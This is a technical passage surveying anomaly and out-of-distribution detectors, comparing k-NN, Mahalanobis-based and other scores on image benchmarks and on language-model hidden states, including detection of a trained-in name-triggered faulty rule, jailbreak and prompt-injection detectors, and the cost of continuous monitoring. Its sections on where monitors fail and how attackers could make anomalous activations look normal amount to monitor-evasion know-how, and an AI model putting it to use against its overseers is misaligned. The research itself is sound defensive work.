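|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For SwinV2-B, the typical difference fell from about 51% to 35% after normalization, though the shared covariance remains a rough approximation. False alarms also became less concentrated in particular classes, coming from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 after.

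### Mahalanobis++ against k-NN

Müller and Hein's corrected detector, Mahalanobis++, divides each reference activation by its length before computing the class means and the covariance, and does the same to each new activation. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 42.5% for the plain Gaussian detector, 34.9% for Mahalanobis++ and 48.9% for k-NN.

Mahalanobis++ beat k-NN on all 44 models. The plain Gaussian detector beat k-NN on 35 of them, which is harder to reconcile with the 2022 results. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, Müller and Hein report 49.5% for the plain Gaussian detector and 67.8% for k-NN, reversing the earlier ranking. The two studies used different trained versions of the network and mostly different OOD images, so the reversal could have several causes.

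If the 2022 baseline kept the extra steps in Lee and colleagues' full method, adjusting the input and combining layers, they may have contributed to its poor result on ImageNet. *WDiscOOD* (2023) left these steps out because they made detection worse on large benchmarks.

The clearest case for normalization is a contrastively trained ResNet-50:

| Detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 95.5% |
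| k-NN | 47.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 44.5% |

Mahalanobis++ keeps the Gaussian assumption and still does slightly better than k-NN, so it would be wrong to conclude from the first two detectors alone that the assumption ruined detection. The vectors' lengths were probably such a problem here because contrastive training works with normalized vectors and does little to constrain their original lengths directly.

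### Where normalization or k-NN does better

L2 normalization made the Gaussian detector worse on three of the 44 models. Two of these are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base-size model and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one. Before normalization, the lengths of both models' activations varied little and had no visible relation to the anomaly score.

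On the same two models, k-NN had FPR95s of 54.3% and 50.6%, about twice those of the plain Gaussian detector. So the Gaussian detector had one of its largest advantages where its assumptions held best.

The architecture and pretraining don't guarantee this good behaviour. Another vision transformer started from the same kind of pretrained checkpoint as the base-size augreg model, but its developers fine-tuned it with a different learning rate and different augmentations. On that model, the plain Gaussian detector reached 54.2%, k-NN 47.5% and Mahalanobis++ 38.2%. Operators would therefore have to measure the lengths on the model they use.

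The third exception is the ResNet-50 with ordinary training, where L2 normalization raised overall FPR95 from 49.5% to 52.0%. It lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on anomalies that resemble ImageNet images, but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on more distant anomalies. ResNet-101 had the same pattern. In these networks, the length of the activation vector seems to help identify distant anomalies, and L2 normalization discards it.

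Müller and Hein say that Mahalanobis++ outperforms k-NN "in all considered cases", but their CIFAR tables contain three small exceptions. k-NN had a lower FPR95 by 0.6 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, by less than 0.1 for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and by 1.3 for a contrastive ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis++ had a slightly higher AUROC in all three, so they are weak evidence for k-NN.

### Three differences in one comparison

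The usual comparison between k-NN and a plain Gaussian detector changes three things at once. The k-NN detector can follow a non-Gaussian shape, it works on normalized vectors, and it ignores the covariance. *WDiscOOD*, for example, normalized the activations for k-NN but applied the Mahalanobis distance to the original ones. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) normalized them for both, which makes the comparison fairer.

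Müller and Hein's results on NINCO allow a rough separation of the three. NINCO is an OOD dataset whose creators removed images that contain ImageNet classes, which contaminate many other OOD datasets. Besides k-NN and the two Gaussian detectors, Müller and Hein tested a cosine score, which measures the angle between an activation and one stored vector for each class. These are the averages over the 44 models:

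| Detector | Ignores length | Uses covariance | Compares with | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | yes | no | individual activations | 61.5% |
| Cosine | yes | no | one vector per class | 53.1% |
| Plain Gaussian | no | yes | class means | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | yes | yes | class means | 42.9% |

Removing length from the Gaussian detector lowers FPR95 by 10.9 points. The cosine score and Mahalanobis++ differ by 10.2 points, mostly because Mahalanobis++ uses the covariance.

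The comparison between k-NN and the cosine score is the most informative about the effect of class shape, because neither method uses length or covariance. The k-NN detector can follow a class of any shape, while the cosine score reduces each class to one direction. Yet the cosine score had the lower FPR95 on all 44 models. On these classifiers, k-NN lost more by giving up class vectors than it gained from being able to follow complicated shapes.

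That loss has two likely causes. First, Müller and Hein used 1,000 neighbours for every ImageNet model, so the neighbours often include activations from other classes. They didn't tune this number for each model, and a smaller one might have worked better. Second, a single stored activation has its own random variation, which a class mean averages out. In the earlier example with one large coordinate, this variation made the anomaly stand out half as clearly.

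Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal give evidence on why the covariance matters. Using CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, they tested how well each principal direction alone separated the two datasets. The directions with the most variance separated them least, but contribute the most to Euclidean distance. L2 normalization doesn't correct this, just as it doesn't correct for a single large coordinate.

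### When should a nonparametric score win?

A nonparametric score has an advantage when normal activations form several unlabelled clusters, as in the example of the ten points on a line. But an operator can also look for the clusters with k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned activations, and repeats.

On NINCO, Müller and Hein report an FPR95 for SSD+ of 66.0% with 100 k-means clusters, 65.7% with 500 and 67.8% with 1,000, using a contrastive ResNet-50. They also report 65.8% for k-NN and 59.6% for Mahalanobis++ with class labels, again using a contrastive ResNet-50. So a Gaussian detector could match k-NN using clusters found without labels, and the number of clusters made little difference. This was a fairly easy case, though, because training had already used labels to pull each class together.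 The clusters might be harder to find in a network trained without labels.

*COMBOOD* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbour distances were more accurate than the Mahalanobis distance for both similar and distant anomalies, using activations from the layer before the class scores. The paper calls one of its Mahalanobis detectors unsupervised. If the comparison used no class labels, we would expect this result from the ten-point example. The result would count against Mahalanobis++ only if the Mahalanobis detector also used normalized activations.

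A curved region of normal activations should also favour k-NN. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) explains that the Mahalanobis distance approximates the normal region with ellipsoids around the class means. Suppose that normal activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the empty centre, which gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while every normal activation gets about 1.4. The centre is 1 away from every point on the circle, so a k-NN detector can easily flag it.

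L2 normalization puts activations on a sphere. It puts new activations there too, which limits the harm from the curvature because none of them can land in the empty centre. A class that covers only a small part of the sphere is also nearly flat. The cosine score's advantage over k-NN suggests that the classes of these 44 models don't curve enough for k-NN to benefit. This is weak evidence about networks whose normal activations don't form compact classes.

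The third case is a reference set too small to estimate a covariance matrix well. With 2,048 coordinates, the matrix has about 2.1 million different entries, so a reference set just large enough to make it invertible still gives poor estimates. If the data are Gaussian and the matrix is estimated from 2,500 activations, the squared distance of a new normal activation is on average about 5.6 times as large as with the true covariance. With 20,000 activations, the factor is only 1.1. The error comes mainly from directions whose variance the sample underestimates.

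*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) notes that a class usually has too few examples to estimate its own covariance matrix, which is one reason to share a matrix across classes. ImageNet has over a million images, which is plenty for estimating a shared matrix, so a shortage of data can't explain the failures of the ordinary class-wise detector.

SSD+'s poor result in 2022 might be partly due to a shortage of images per class. The formula in *SSD* gives each cluster its own covariance matrix, and an ImageNet class has too few images to estimate one in 2,048 dimensions. Müller and Hein instead describe SSD+ as using one shared matrix on normalized activations, so implementations may differ. If Sun and colleagues used a separate matrix for each class, the gap between 63.24% and 38.47% partly reflects an estimation problem that a shared matrix would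 have avoided.

None of these studies compares k-NN with a Gaussian detector on reference sets with fewer activations than coordinates. With so little data, k-NN's advantage over a Gaussian detector that uses only the variances is uncertain, because both ignore the relationships between coordinates.

### Hybrids and newer benchmarks

A k-NN detector can use the covariance too. One would normalize the activations, whiten them with the shared covariance matrix, and then take the k-th smallest of the distances

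$$\sqrt{(z-z_i)^\top\,\Sigma_w^{-1}\,(z-z_i)}.$$

This detector is Mahalanobis++ with individual activations in place of class means, so comparing the two would show directly whether following the shape of the data helps. It needs $\Sigma_w$ because whitening with the covariance of the whole reference set would shrink the differences between classes. No published work appears to test this detector on these benchmarks.

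Researchers have tried other combinations. NNguide multiplies a nearest-neighbour score by the energy score, which comes from the network's class outputs. In Müller and Hein's tests, it lowered the average FPR95 from 48.9% for k-NN alone to 44.8%, still well above the 34.9% of Mahalanobis++. *COMBOOD* combines nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances. It also tested using the Mahalanobis part to score the features' extreme values, which worked for many distant anomalies but not for those similar to normal data.

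*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) suggests that a fixed choice between raw and normalized activations is too crude. Across many image models, it found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors depends strongly on the model. Performance varied with the local intrinsic dimension of normal activations and with how quickly their variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. The paper introduces a normalization that keeps each vector's direction but rescales its length by an adjustable amount. Choosing that amount from normal data alone beat the fixed normalizations in most settings. This could help with models like the augreg transformers, where removing length completely made detection worse.

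*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) supports Müller and Hein's ranking on a harder benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images. It tested 21 detectors on eight image models, and Mahalanobis++ or a relative version of it was best on six of the models. The relative version subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole reference set, to discount deviations common to all classes. But the lead over the second-best detector was small: 2.1 points on ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3-7B. Even the best combination of model and detector missed 64.4% of the anomalies.

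## How well do neighbour-based scores work on language-model hidden states?

In the most direct comparison on language models, a neighbour-based score and a Gaussian score did about equally well. Both were nearly perfect on some tasks and close to chance on others, and they mostly did well and badly on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues ran this comparison on their "quirky" models, which were trained to follow a faulty rule when the prompt contains a Bob-like name.

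### The quirky models

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned on sets of questions about arithmetic, science, text sentiment and other subjects. One set asks whether a named person thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Bob's rule for answering is sometimes right, so prompts that name him often lead to the same answer as the other kind of prompt.

EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's research group, had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the test, in which every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob. A detector could therefore succeed by detecting the name alone, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set combined four of the Alice-like names with the easiest quarter of the questions, and the test set combined the last twelve names of each kind with the hardest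 quarter. Even the normal test prompts therefore had names and a difficulty level that were absent from the reference set. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

Their neighbour-based score was LOF, which compares the density around an activation with the density around its neighbours. They report no results for plain k-NN distance, although it clearly beat LOF on image classifiers. They also don't mention normalizing the activations.

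### LOF against the Mahalanobis distance

The mean AUROC on Mistral was 0.846 for LOF and 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.762 and 0.741 on Llama. These averages suggest a small advantage for LOF, but the results for individual tasks don't support it.

The two Mistral figures may not be comparable. The 0.846 for LOF is the average after combining the scores from all layers, and the paper gives no combined results for the Mahalanobis distance on the individual Mistral tasks. Averaging the AUROCs of the separate layers instead gives 0.749 for LOF and 0.757 for the Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier update, EleutherAI combined the layers for both scores. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871, compared with the same 0.846 for LOF, and scored higher on eight of nine tasks.

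On Llama, LOF's lead comes entirely from SciQ, a set of science questions on which LOF scored 0.572 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.365. Without SciQ, both average 0.783. But Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob-like names on SciQ, so there was no anomalous behaviour to find. The paper says it excluded such cases, but its Llama averages can be reproduced only by including them. On the seven tasks where Llama did learn the behaviour, the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 and LOF 0.843.

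The table gives the AUROC for each task with all layers combined. The Mistral figures come from EleutherAI's update, and the Llama figures come from the paper.

| Task | Mistral, LOF | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Llama, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
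| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.491 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.988 | 0.583 | 0.517 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.488 | 0.541 |
| Inference between sentences (NLI) | 0.513 | 0.568 | 0.558 | 0.532 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.365 |

The model and task mattered far more than the choice of score. On city populations, for example, both scores were nearly perfect on Mistral and close to chance on Llama. Llama did follow Bob's rule on that task, so both detectors missed behaviour that was present.

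EleutherAI also tested isolation forests on Mistral's hidden states, which the later paper leaves out. The forest averaged 0.672 across individual layers and the nine tasks, compared with 0.749 for LOF and 0.739 for the Mahalanobis distance. It had only 20 trees, which at the usual depth can test at most 160 of the 4,096 coordinates. Even so, at layer 13 it scored above 0.97 on all four arithmetic tasks and on city populations. The anomalies there must have shifted many coordinates, since the forest could find them using so few. But the researchers chose layer 13 because the forest's average test score was highest there, and an operator without known anomalies couldn't choose a layer that way.

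### Why the same tasks are hard for both scores

Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of LOF and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97, so a layer that worked well for one almost always worked well for the other. This suggests that something about the activations makes a task easy or hard for both scores. The two may still flag different prompts, because detectors with the same AUROC can miss different anomalies.

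Johnston and colleagues looked for this in the separation between the two kinds of prompt. For each layer, let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of both groups together. The separation is

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the means divided by the total variance. No Mahalanobis detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was SciQ, where the correct answer was nearly always "true" in the reference set and nearly always "false" in the test.

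An idealised example shows why the change comes in this range. Suppose the activations in each group have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the detector knows the mean and covariance of the normal activations exactly. We can then calculate how well the Mahalanobis distance separates the groups, and how well a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both could separate them.

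| Separation $S$ | Distance between the means | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, labelled linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.63 | above 0.999 |
| 0.03 | 11.1 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 20.5 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The classifier can find the one direction in which the groups differ. A detector fitted only to normal data adds up deviations in all 4,096 directions, so ordinary variation hides a small difference. LOF also measures distance over all the coordinates, which may be why it fails on the same tasks. So $S$ can be low even when a linear classifier would separate the groups almost perfectly, although the paper calls it a measure of linear separation.

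An operator can't calculate $S$ in advance, because that requires examples of the anomaly. In a later update, EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need them, but the variance of the model's outputs explained only about a fifth of the variation in $S$. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging in the update and gave the work a lower priority afterwards.

### Features matter more than the score

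If LOF and the Mahalanobis distance fail in the same places, changing the activations they score may help more than switching from one to the other. Combining layers raised the average for LOF from 0.749 to 0.846 on Mistral, and for the Mahalanobis distance from 0.739 to 0.871 in EleutherAI's tests. Both gains are much larger than the difference between the two scores.

Johnston and colleagues also tried features other than activations. For each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens), they used attribution patching to estimate how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if the head's output were replaced with its average. On Mistral's NLI task, LOF reached 0.957 on these estimates, compared with 0.513 on activations, and the Mahalanobis distance rose to 0.908. But on the sentiment task, LOF fell from 0.658 to 0.432. Averaged over all tasks, LOF did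 about equally well on both kinds of feature, and simply combining them did not improve results.

Llama's results changed little when the researchers transformed its activations first. One transformation was a normalizing flow, a trained network that maps a complicated distribution to a simple one. The flow might have helped if a complicated distribution had been the Gaussian detector's main problem, but the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.737 with the flow and 0.741 without it. The flow was trained on Llama's activations from before its training on the quirky questions, so a flow fitted to the reference set could still help.

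Even so, the activations contained information that both scores missed. The best detector on Mistral, quantum entropy, also used a batch of unlabelled test prompts. It finds the direction in which this batch varies most, compared with the reference set, and gives extra weight to deviations in that direction. If the batch contains many anomalies of the same kind, this direction is likely to point towards them. On Mistral's sentiment task, its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.687 for the Mahalanobis distance. On NLI it was 0.814, compared with 0.568. Because the method needs a batch, it helps an operator who can collect suspicious behaviour and examine it later, but not one who has to stop the first anomaly when it happens.

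### Names or reasoning?

A high AUROC in this test doesn't show that a detector detected the faulty rule, because it may have responded only to the model sorting names into two kinds. Mistral's results on modular addition support this explanation. According to the paper, Mistral didn't learn to behave differently for Bob-like names on that task, yet the combined AUROC was 0.999 for LOF and 1.000 for the Mahalanobis distance.

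In the paper's Mistral results, LOF scored 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob would agree and 0.807 where they would disagree. So the detector works even when the answer isn't unusual, as a mechanistic anomaly detector should. But a detector of names would produce the same result. Telling the two apart would require test prompts in which a Bob-like name appears but the model reasons as it does for Alice.

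### Neighbours of safe text

The behaviour tested in the quirky models is artificial and has a simple trigger. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applied neighbour-based features to harmful text and jailbreak prompts, using a reference set of about 40,000 safe prompts. The vectors came from three separate text encoders, not from the protected model's hidden states, so the results are about detecting unusual text rather than unusual processing inside the model.

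The method draws a ball around each safe vector that reaches to its k-th nearest safe neighbour. For a new prompt, it computes four features with each encoder:

- Precision records whether the prompt lies inside any ball.
- Density depends on how many of the balls contain it.
- Recall uses a ball around the new prompt that reaches to its k-th neighbour in the batch of prompts under test, and measures the share of safe vectors inside.
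- Coverage records whether that ball contains any safe vector at all.

The method then fits a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine to these twelve numbers, again using only safe prompts. Neither version assumes that the original data has a particular shape, but the Gaussian version does assume one for the twelve numbers.

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch. If a batch contains many similar attacks, an attack's nearest neighbours are other attacks, so its ball is small and probably contains no safe vectors. A lone attack among safe prompts has a larger ball, which may well contain safe vectors. A new kind of attack could therefore be harder to detect than one with many similar attacks in the batch, as with quantum entropy.

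With the support vector machine, AUROC was between 0.963 and 0.994 on six sets of toxic or hateful text. On adversarial and jailbreak prompts it varied much more, from 0.958 on AdvBench to 0.810 on HarmBench, 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest. The headline 2.0% false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones, which is a different convention from the one behind the FPR95 figures for images.

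In these tests, the safe and harmful texts came from different datasets. Many of the harmful texts were social-media posts or comments, while the safe ones were mostly instructions to an assistant. A detector could score well just by telling these kinds of writing apart, which may partly explain why results were better on toxic posts than on most of the jailbreak prompts.

The evidence that neighbour-based scores work better than a Gaussian is also mixed. A baseline Gaussian mixture on one encoder's vectors reached only 0.62 to 0.73 on the toxicity sets, but Ganguly and colleagues used three encoders for their own method, so its advantage may come partly from the additional features. In a separate illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944, while ordinary distance from the mean reached 0.733.

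### Reference sets that include attacks

The detectors so far store only normal examples, apart from those that also use the unlabelled test batch. Other neighbour-based methods, such as SALLIE by Azov and colleagues, also store labelled attacks, which makes them classifiers of known failures. SALLIE's reference set has about 45,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 jailbreaks and prompt injections, in both text and images. At each layer, SALLIE scores a new input by the share of attacks among its $k$ nearest neighbours, then averages these scores over a range of layers.

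The ten-point example shows how different this is from a k-NN distance. Suppose an operator stores the ten trusted activations together with three known attacks at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, labelled as attacks. With $k=3$, the two methods give these scores:

| New activation | Distance to the third trusted neighbour | Attacks among the three nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (ordinary) | 0.1 | 0 of 3 |
| 6.0 (repeats a known attack) | 3.0 | 3 of 3 |
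| 0 (new kind of anomaly) | 2.9 | 0 of 3 |
| −6 (new kind of anomaly) | 3.0 | 0 of 3 |

The distance flags all three anomalies. The share of attacks among the neighbours flags only the anomaly that resembles a stored attack, and it would still be zero for an activation at −6,000, because it ignores how far away the neighbours are. But labels have an advantage when attacks lie close to normal activations, because a few stored attacks can identify others like them even when their distance from normal data might be too small to stand out.

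SALLIE's results on images varied widely between benchmarks and models. With Gemma-3, it caught about 99% of the prompt injections from one benchmark but missed all 140 from another, ASTRA. With Phi-3.5, it caught all the attacks from both. Both models used the same stored examples, so the choice of examples can't fully explain the misses. When the researchers averaged Gemma-3's activations over all positions, instead of using only the last one, SALLIE missed only 24% of the ASTRA attacks, but the averaging also caused false alarms on more than 80% of harmless text.

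Azov and colleagues also compared SALLIE with an earlier detector, K-nearest Contrastive Detection. That method first learns a projection of the hidden states from labelled examples, then scores an input using its nearest neighbours in separate harmless and malicious reference sets. The comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs accepted:

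| Model | SALLIE | K-nearest Contrastive Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

On Phi-3.5, SALLIE and the contrastive method nearly tie but make very different kinds of error. On text, SALLIE raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless prompts but missed 39% of jailbreaks and 32% of injections. The contrastive method missed 17% of jailbreaks and almost no injections, but raised false alarms on 32% of harmless prompts. The study doesn't test the distance to harmless activations alone, so we can't tell from it how much the stored attacks add.

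A third arrangement stores only harmful examples and flags a prompt that is close to them. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a method called LADE. Instead of hidden states, LADE uses the probabilities that a model gives to 500 selected tokens at the start of its answer. Because the stored examples are all harmful, the usual anomaly rule is reversed, and a small average distance to the five nearest examples means that the prompt is probably harmful.

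LADE uses this design because harmful requests form a tight cluster in these probabilities, while harmless ones vary widely. *Trust The Typical* assumes nearly the opposite, that safe prompts are concentrated and harmful ones fall outside. Both can be true because the two methods use different features. LADE selects the tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests, and models trained for safety may react similarly to many kinds of harmful request. This approach works for requests the model treats as harmful, but there is no reason to expect the same reaction to an unforeseen failure such as a backdoor.

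A classifier trained on labelled examples of one kind of failure can be unreliable at detecting another. Johnston and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements and used it to look for Bob-like behaviour on Mistral. It scored 0.912 on city populations and 0.842 on hemispheres, but 0.41 on addition and 0.52 on sentiment. Its average of 0.642 was well below that of LOF, which used no examples of any failure.

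Even with examples of the failure it is meant to catch, a detector may not work if an attacker has trained the model to make its anomalous activations look normal. Keenan and colleagues try to avoid this weakness with a test that doesn't rely on activations.

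## How does the cost grow with the size of the reference set?

An exact k-NN detector keeps every reference activation and compares each new one with all of them, so its memory and scoring time grow in proportion to the reference set. A Gaussian detector takes longer to fit on a larger set, but afterwards its memory and scoring time depend only on the number of coordinates. With the usual settings, an isolation forest's memory and running time depend on neither the size of the reference set nor the number of coordinates.

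### Operations and memory

Let $n$ be the number of reference activations and $d$ the number of coordinates. The squared distance between a new activation $z$ and a stored one $z_i$ expands to

$$\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2+\lVert z_i\rVert^2-2\,z^\top z_i .$$

The detector can compute the lengths of the stored activations in advance, so nearly all the remaining computation is the product $z^\top z_i$, which takes about $d$ multiplications and $d$ additions for each stored activation. A Gaussian detector instead multiplies $z-\mu$ by the $d\times d$ matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$. A forest of $t$ trees, each grown on $\psi$ activations, makes at most $t\log_2\psi$ comparisons.

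| | Exact k-NN | Pooled Gaussian | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | storing the activations | about $2nd^2$ operations, plus order $d^3$ for the inverse | about $t\psi\log_2\psi$ comparisons |
| Numbers stored | $nd$ | $d^2+d$ | order $t\psi$ |
| Scoring one activation | $2nd$ operations | $2d^2$ operations | $t\log_2\psi$ comparisons |

The k-NN detector needs about $n/d$ times as much storage and scoring work as the Gaussian, so it needs less of both only when there are fewer reference activations ($n$) than coordinates ($d$). The full Gaussian detector doesn't work in that case, because its covariance matrix has no inverse.

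### A million activations with 4,096 coordinates

For a million reference activations from one layer of a language model with 4,096 coordinates, the formulas give these figures:

| | Exact k-NN | Pooled Gaussian | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | – | 34 trillion operations | about 200,000 comparisons |
| Memory | 8.2 GB (16-bit numbers) | 67 MB (32-bit numbers) | about 0.3 MB |
| Scoring one activation | 8.2 billion operations | 34 million operations | at most 800 comparisons |

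A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. Exact k-NN at a single layer therefore takes half as many operations as running the model, while the Gaussian takes about 0.2% as many.

Fitting the Gaussian takes about as many operations as running the model on 2,100 tokens. Collecting a reference set of a million activations takes far more, because the model must process at least a million tokens. The forest draws at most 100 × 256 = 25,600 activations, so an operator who plans to use only a forest needn't collect more.

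Continuous monitoring multiplies these costs by the number of layers and tokens. If the model has 32 layers and the operator scores every token at every layer, the totals are:

| Detector | Memory | Work per token | Compared with the model's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact k-NN | 262 GB | 262 billion operations | 16 times as much |
| Pooled Gaussian | 2.1 GB | 1.1 billion operations | 7% |
| Isolation forest | about 10 MB | at most 25,600 comparisons | negligible |

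k-NN takes much less computation if it scores only the last token of each prompt. With a 500-token prompt, the model performs about 8 trillion operations, and k-NN at all 32 layers adds only 3%. The detector still needs 262 GB of memory. Scoring every token also requires a reference set that covers every position in a text, so a million activations represent only 2,000 texts of 500 tokens.

The driving-scene detector of Galesso and colleagues has the same problem, because it scores every patch of an image. One of their transformers divides each image into 45 × 80 = 3,600 patches. Comparing each patch with 100,000 stored activations takes 360 million distance calculations per image.

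Operation counts also leave out the time needed to read the reference set from memory. A processor that reads 2 TB per second needs about 4 ms to read 8.2 GB, however fast it can multiply. Scoring many activations together reduces the reading time per activation, because the processor reads each stored vector once for the whole batch. Faiss, a widely used open-source library for vector search, does this by turning large batches into a matrix multiplication (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, *The Faiss library*, 2024). A monitor that has to score each token before the model produces the next one can batch only across users or layers, and batching across layers doesn't save reads because different layers have different reference sets.

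### One percent of ImageNet

An operator can often discard most of the reference set with little loss. Sun and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with a random 1% of the training images, about 13 per class. On the contrastively trained network, FPR95 rose by less than a point:

| Detector | Reference images | FPR95 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, k = 1,000 | all 1.28 million | 38.47% | 10.47 ms |
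| k-NN, k = 10 | random 1% | 39.18% | 7.04 ms |
| Gaussian (SSD+) | all 1.28 million | 63.24% | 28.31 ms |

On the network with ordinary training, the smaller set did very slightly better, with 54.32% against 54.68%.

The small set works because Sun and colleagues reduced $k$ in the same proportion, so both distances estimate the radius of a ball that holds about 0.08% of normal activations. The estimate from the small set is noisier because the number of sampled activations in a ball of fixed size varies by about 32% when the average is 10, compared with 3% when it is 1,000. But this variation has little effect on the radius in high dimensions. If the activations have an intrinsic dimension of 20, a 32% error in the count changes the radius by about 1.6%.

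A detector with a large $k$ also can't make use of small groups of similar images, so shrinking the reference set loses little detail. With $k=1{,}000$, an isolated group of 500 similar images looks unusual even when the whole group is in the reference set. Galesso and colleagues used three neighbours, so their detector could benefit from small groups, and its performance was still improving when the reference set reached a million activations. Sun and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that 1% of the reference set is enough when $k$ is small.

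### Why was the Gaussian slower?

The class-wise Gaussian detector took almost three times as long as exact k-NN over all of ImageNet, which seems to contradict the formulas. With 2,048 coordinates and 1,000 classes, the Gaussian detector can multiply the activation by a whitening matrix once and then measure its distance to each class mean. This takes about 12 million operations, whereas exact k-NN takes 5.2 billion.

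The implementation is probably the reason. A program that repeats the matrix multiplication for every class performs 8.4 billion operations, more than k-NN does. This is only a guess, because Sun and colleagues don't say how they computed the Gaussian score, but it shows that the method doesn't inherently take 28.31 ms.

The reported times also include running the network. Scoring images by the ordinary softmax output took 7.04 ms, so searching the full reference set with k-NN added about 3.4 ms, and searching 1% of it added too little to measure. At 32 bits per value, the full set occupies 10.5 GB. Reading it in 3.4 ms would require a bandwidth of about 3 TB per second, which suggests that the images were scored in batches. A monitor handling one input at a time might be slower.

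Other measurements vary just as much. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports 16 ms and nearly 20 GiB for an exact search through the same number of ImageNet activations. If each activation had 2,048 coordinates, 20 GiB corresponds to 64-bit numbers, so 16-bit storage would need a quarter of that memory. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), k-NN with 16-bit storage took 4% to 26% longer than a score based on the network's outputs. Searching only within the predicted class took 7% to 32% longer than the same score, so it saved no time, even though it should require far fewer distance calculations.

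### Approximate search

When the reference set has to stay large, an approximate search can avoid most of the comparisons. Exact methods that skip distant regions work in a few dimensions, but Douze and colleagues note that in high dimensions these methods are no faster than comparing against every reference point. Douze and colleagues also describe three common approximations, which software often combines.

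**Inverted lists.** The software groups the stored activations into $K$ clusters with k-means. For a new activation, it finds the $P$ nearest cluster centres and searches only the activations in those clusters. If the clusters are equally large, the number of distance calculations is

$$K+\frac{Pn}{K},$$

which is smallest when $K=\sqrt{Pn}$. With a million activations and $P=10$, the best $K$ is about 3,160, and the search needs about 6,300 distances instead of a million. In Douze and colleagues' tests on image descriptors with 128 coordinates, search time grew roughly as $n^{0.34}$ when they required the search to find the true nearest neighbour 90% of the time. Ten times as many stored vectors then take only 2.2 times as long. When they required 99%, the exponent was 0.45 and the factor is 2.8.

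**Graph search** links each stored activation to some of its neighbours and to a few distant activations. A search starts at one stored activation and repeatedly follows links towards the new one, keeping a list of the most promising activations to continue from. Douze and colleagues recommend graphs mainly for fewer than a million vectors, since building them becomes slow beyond ten million. For activations with 4,096 16-bit coordinates, storing 64 links of 4 bytes each adds only 3% to the memory needed. Faiss's graph indexes don't support deleting activations, which is inconvenient if an operator discovers contaminated examples in the reference set.

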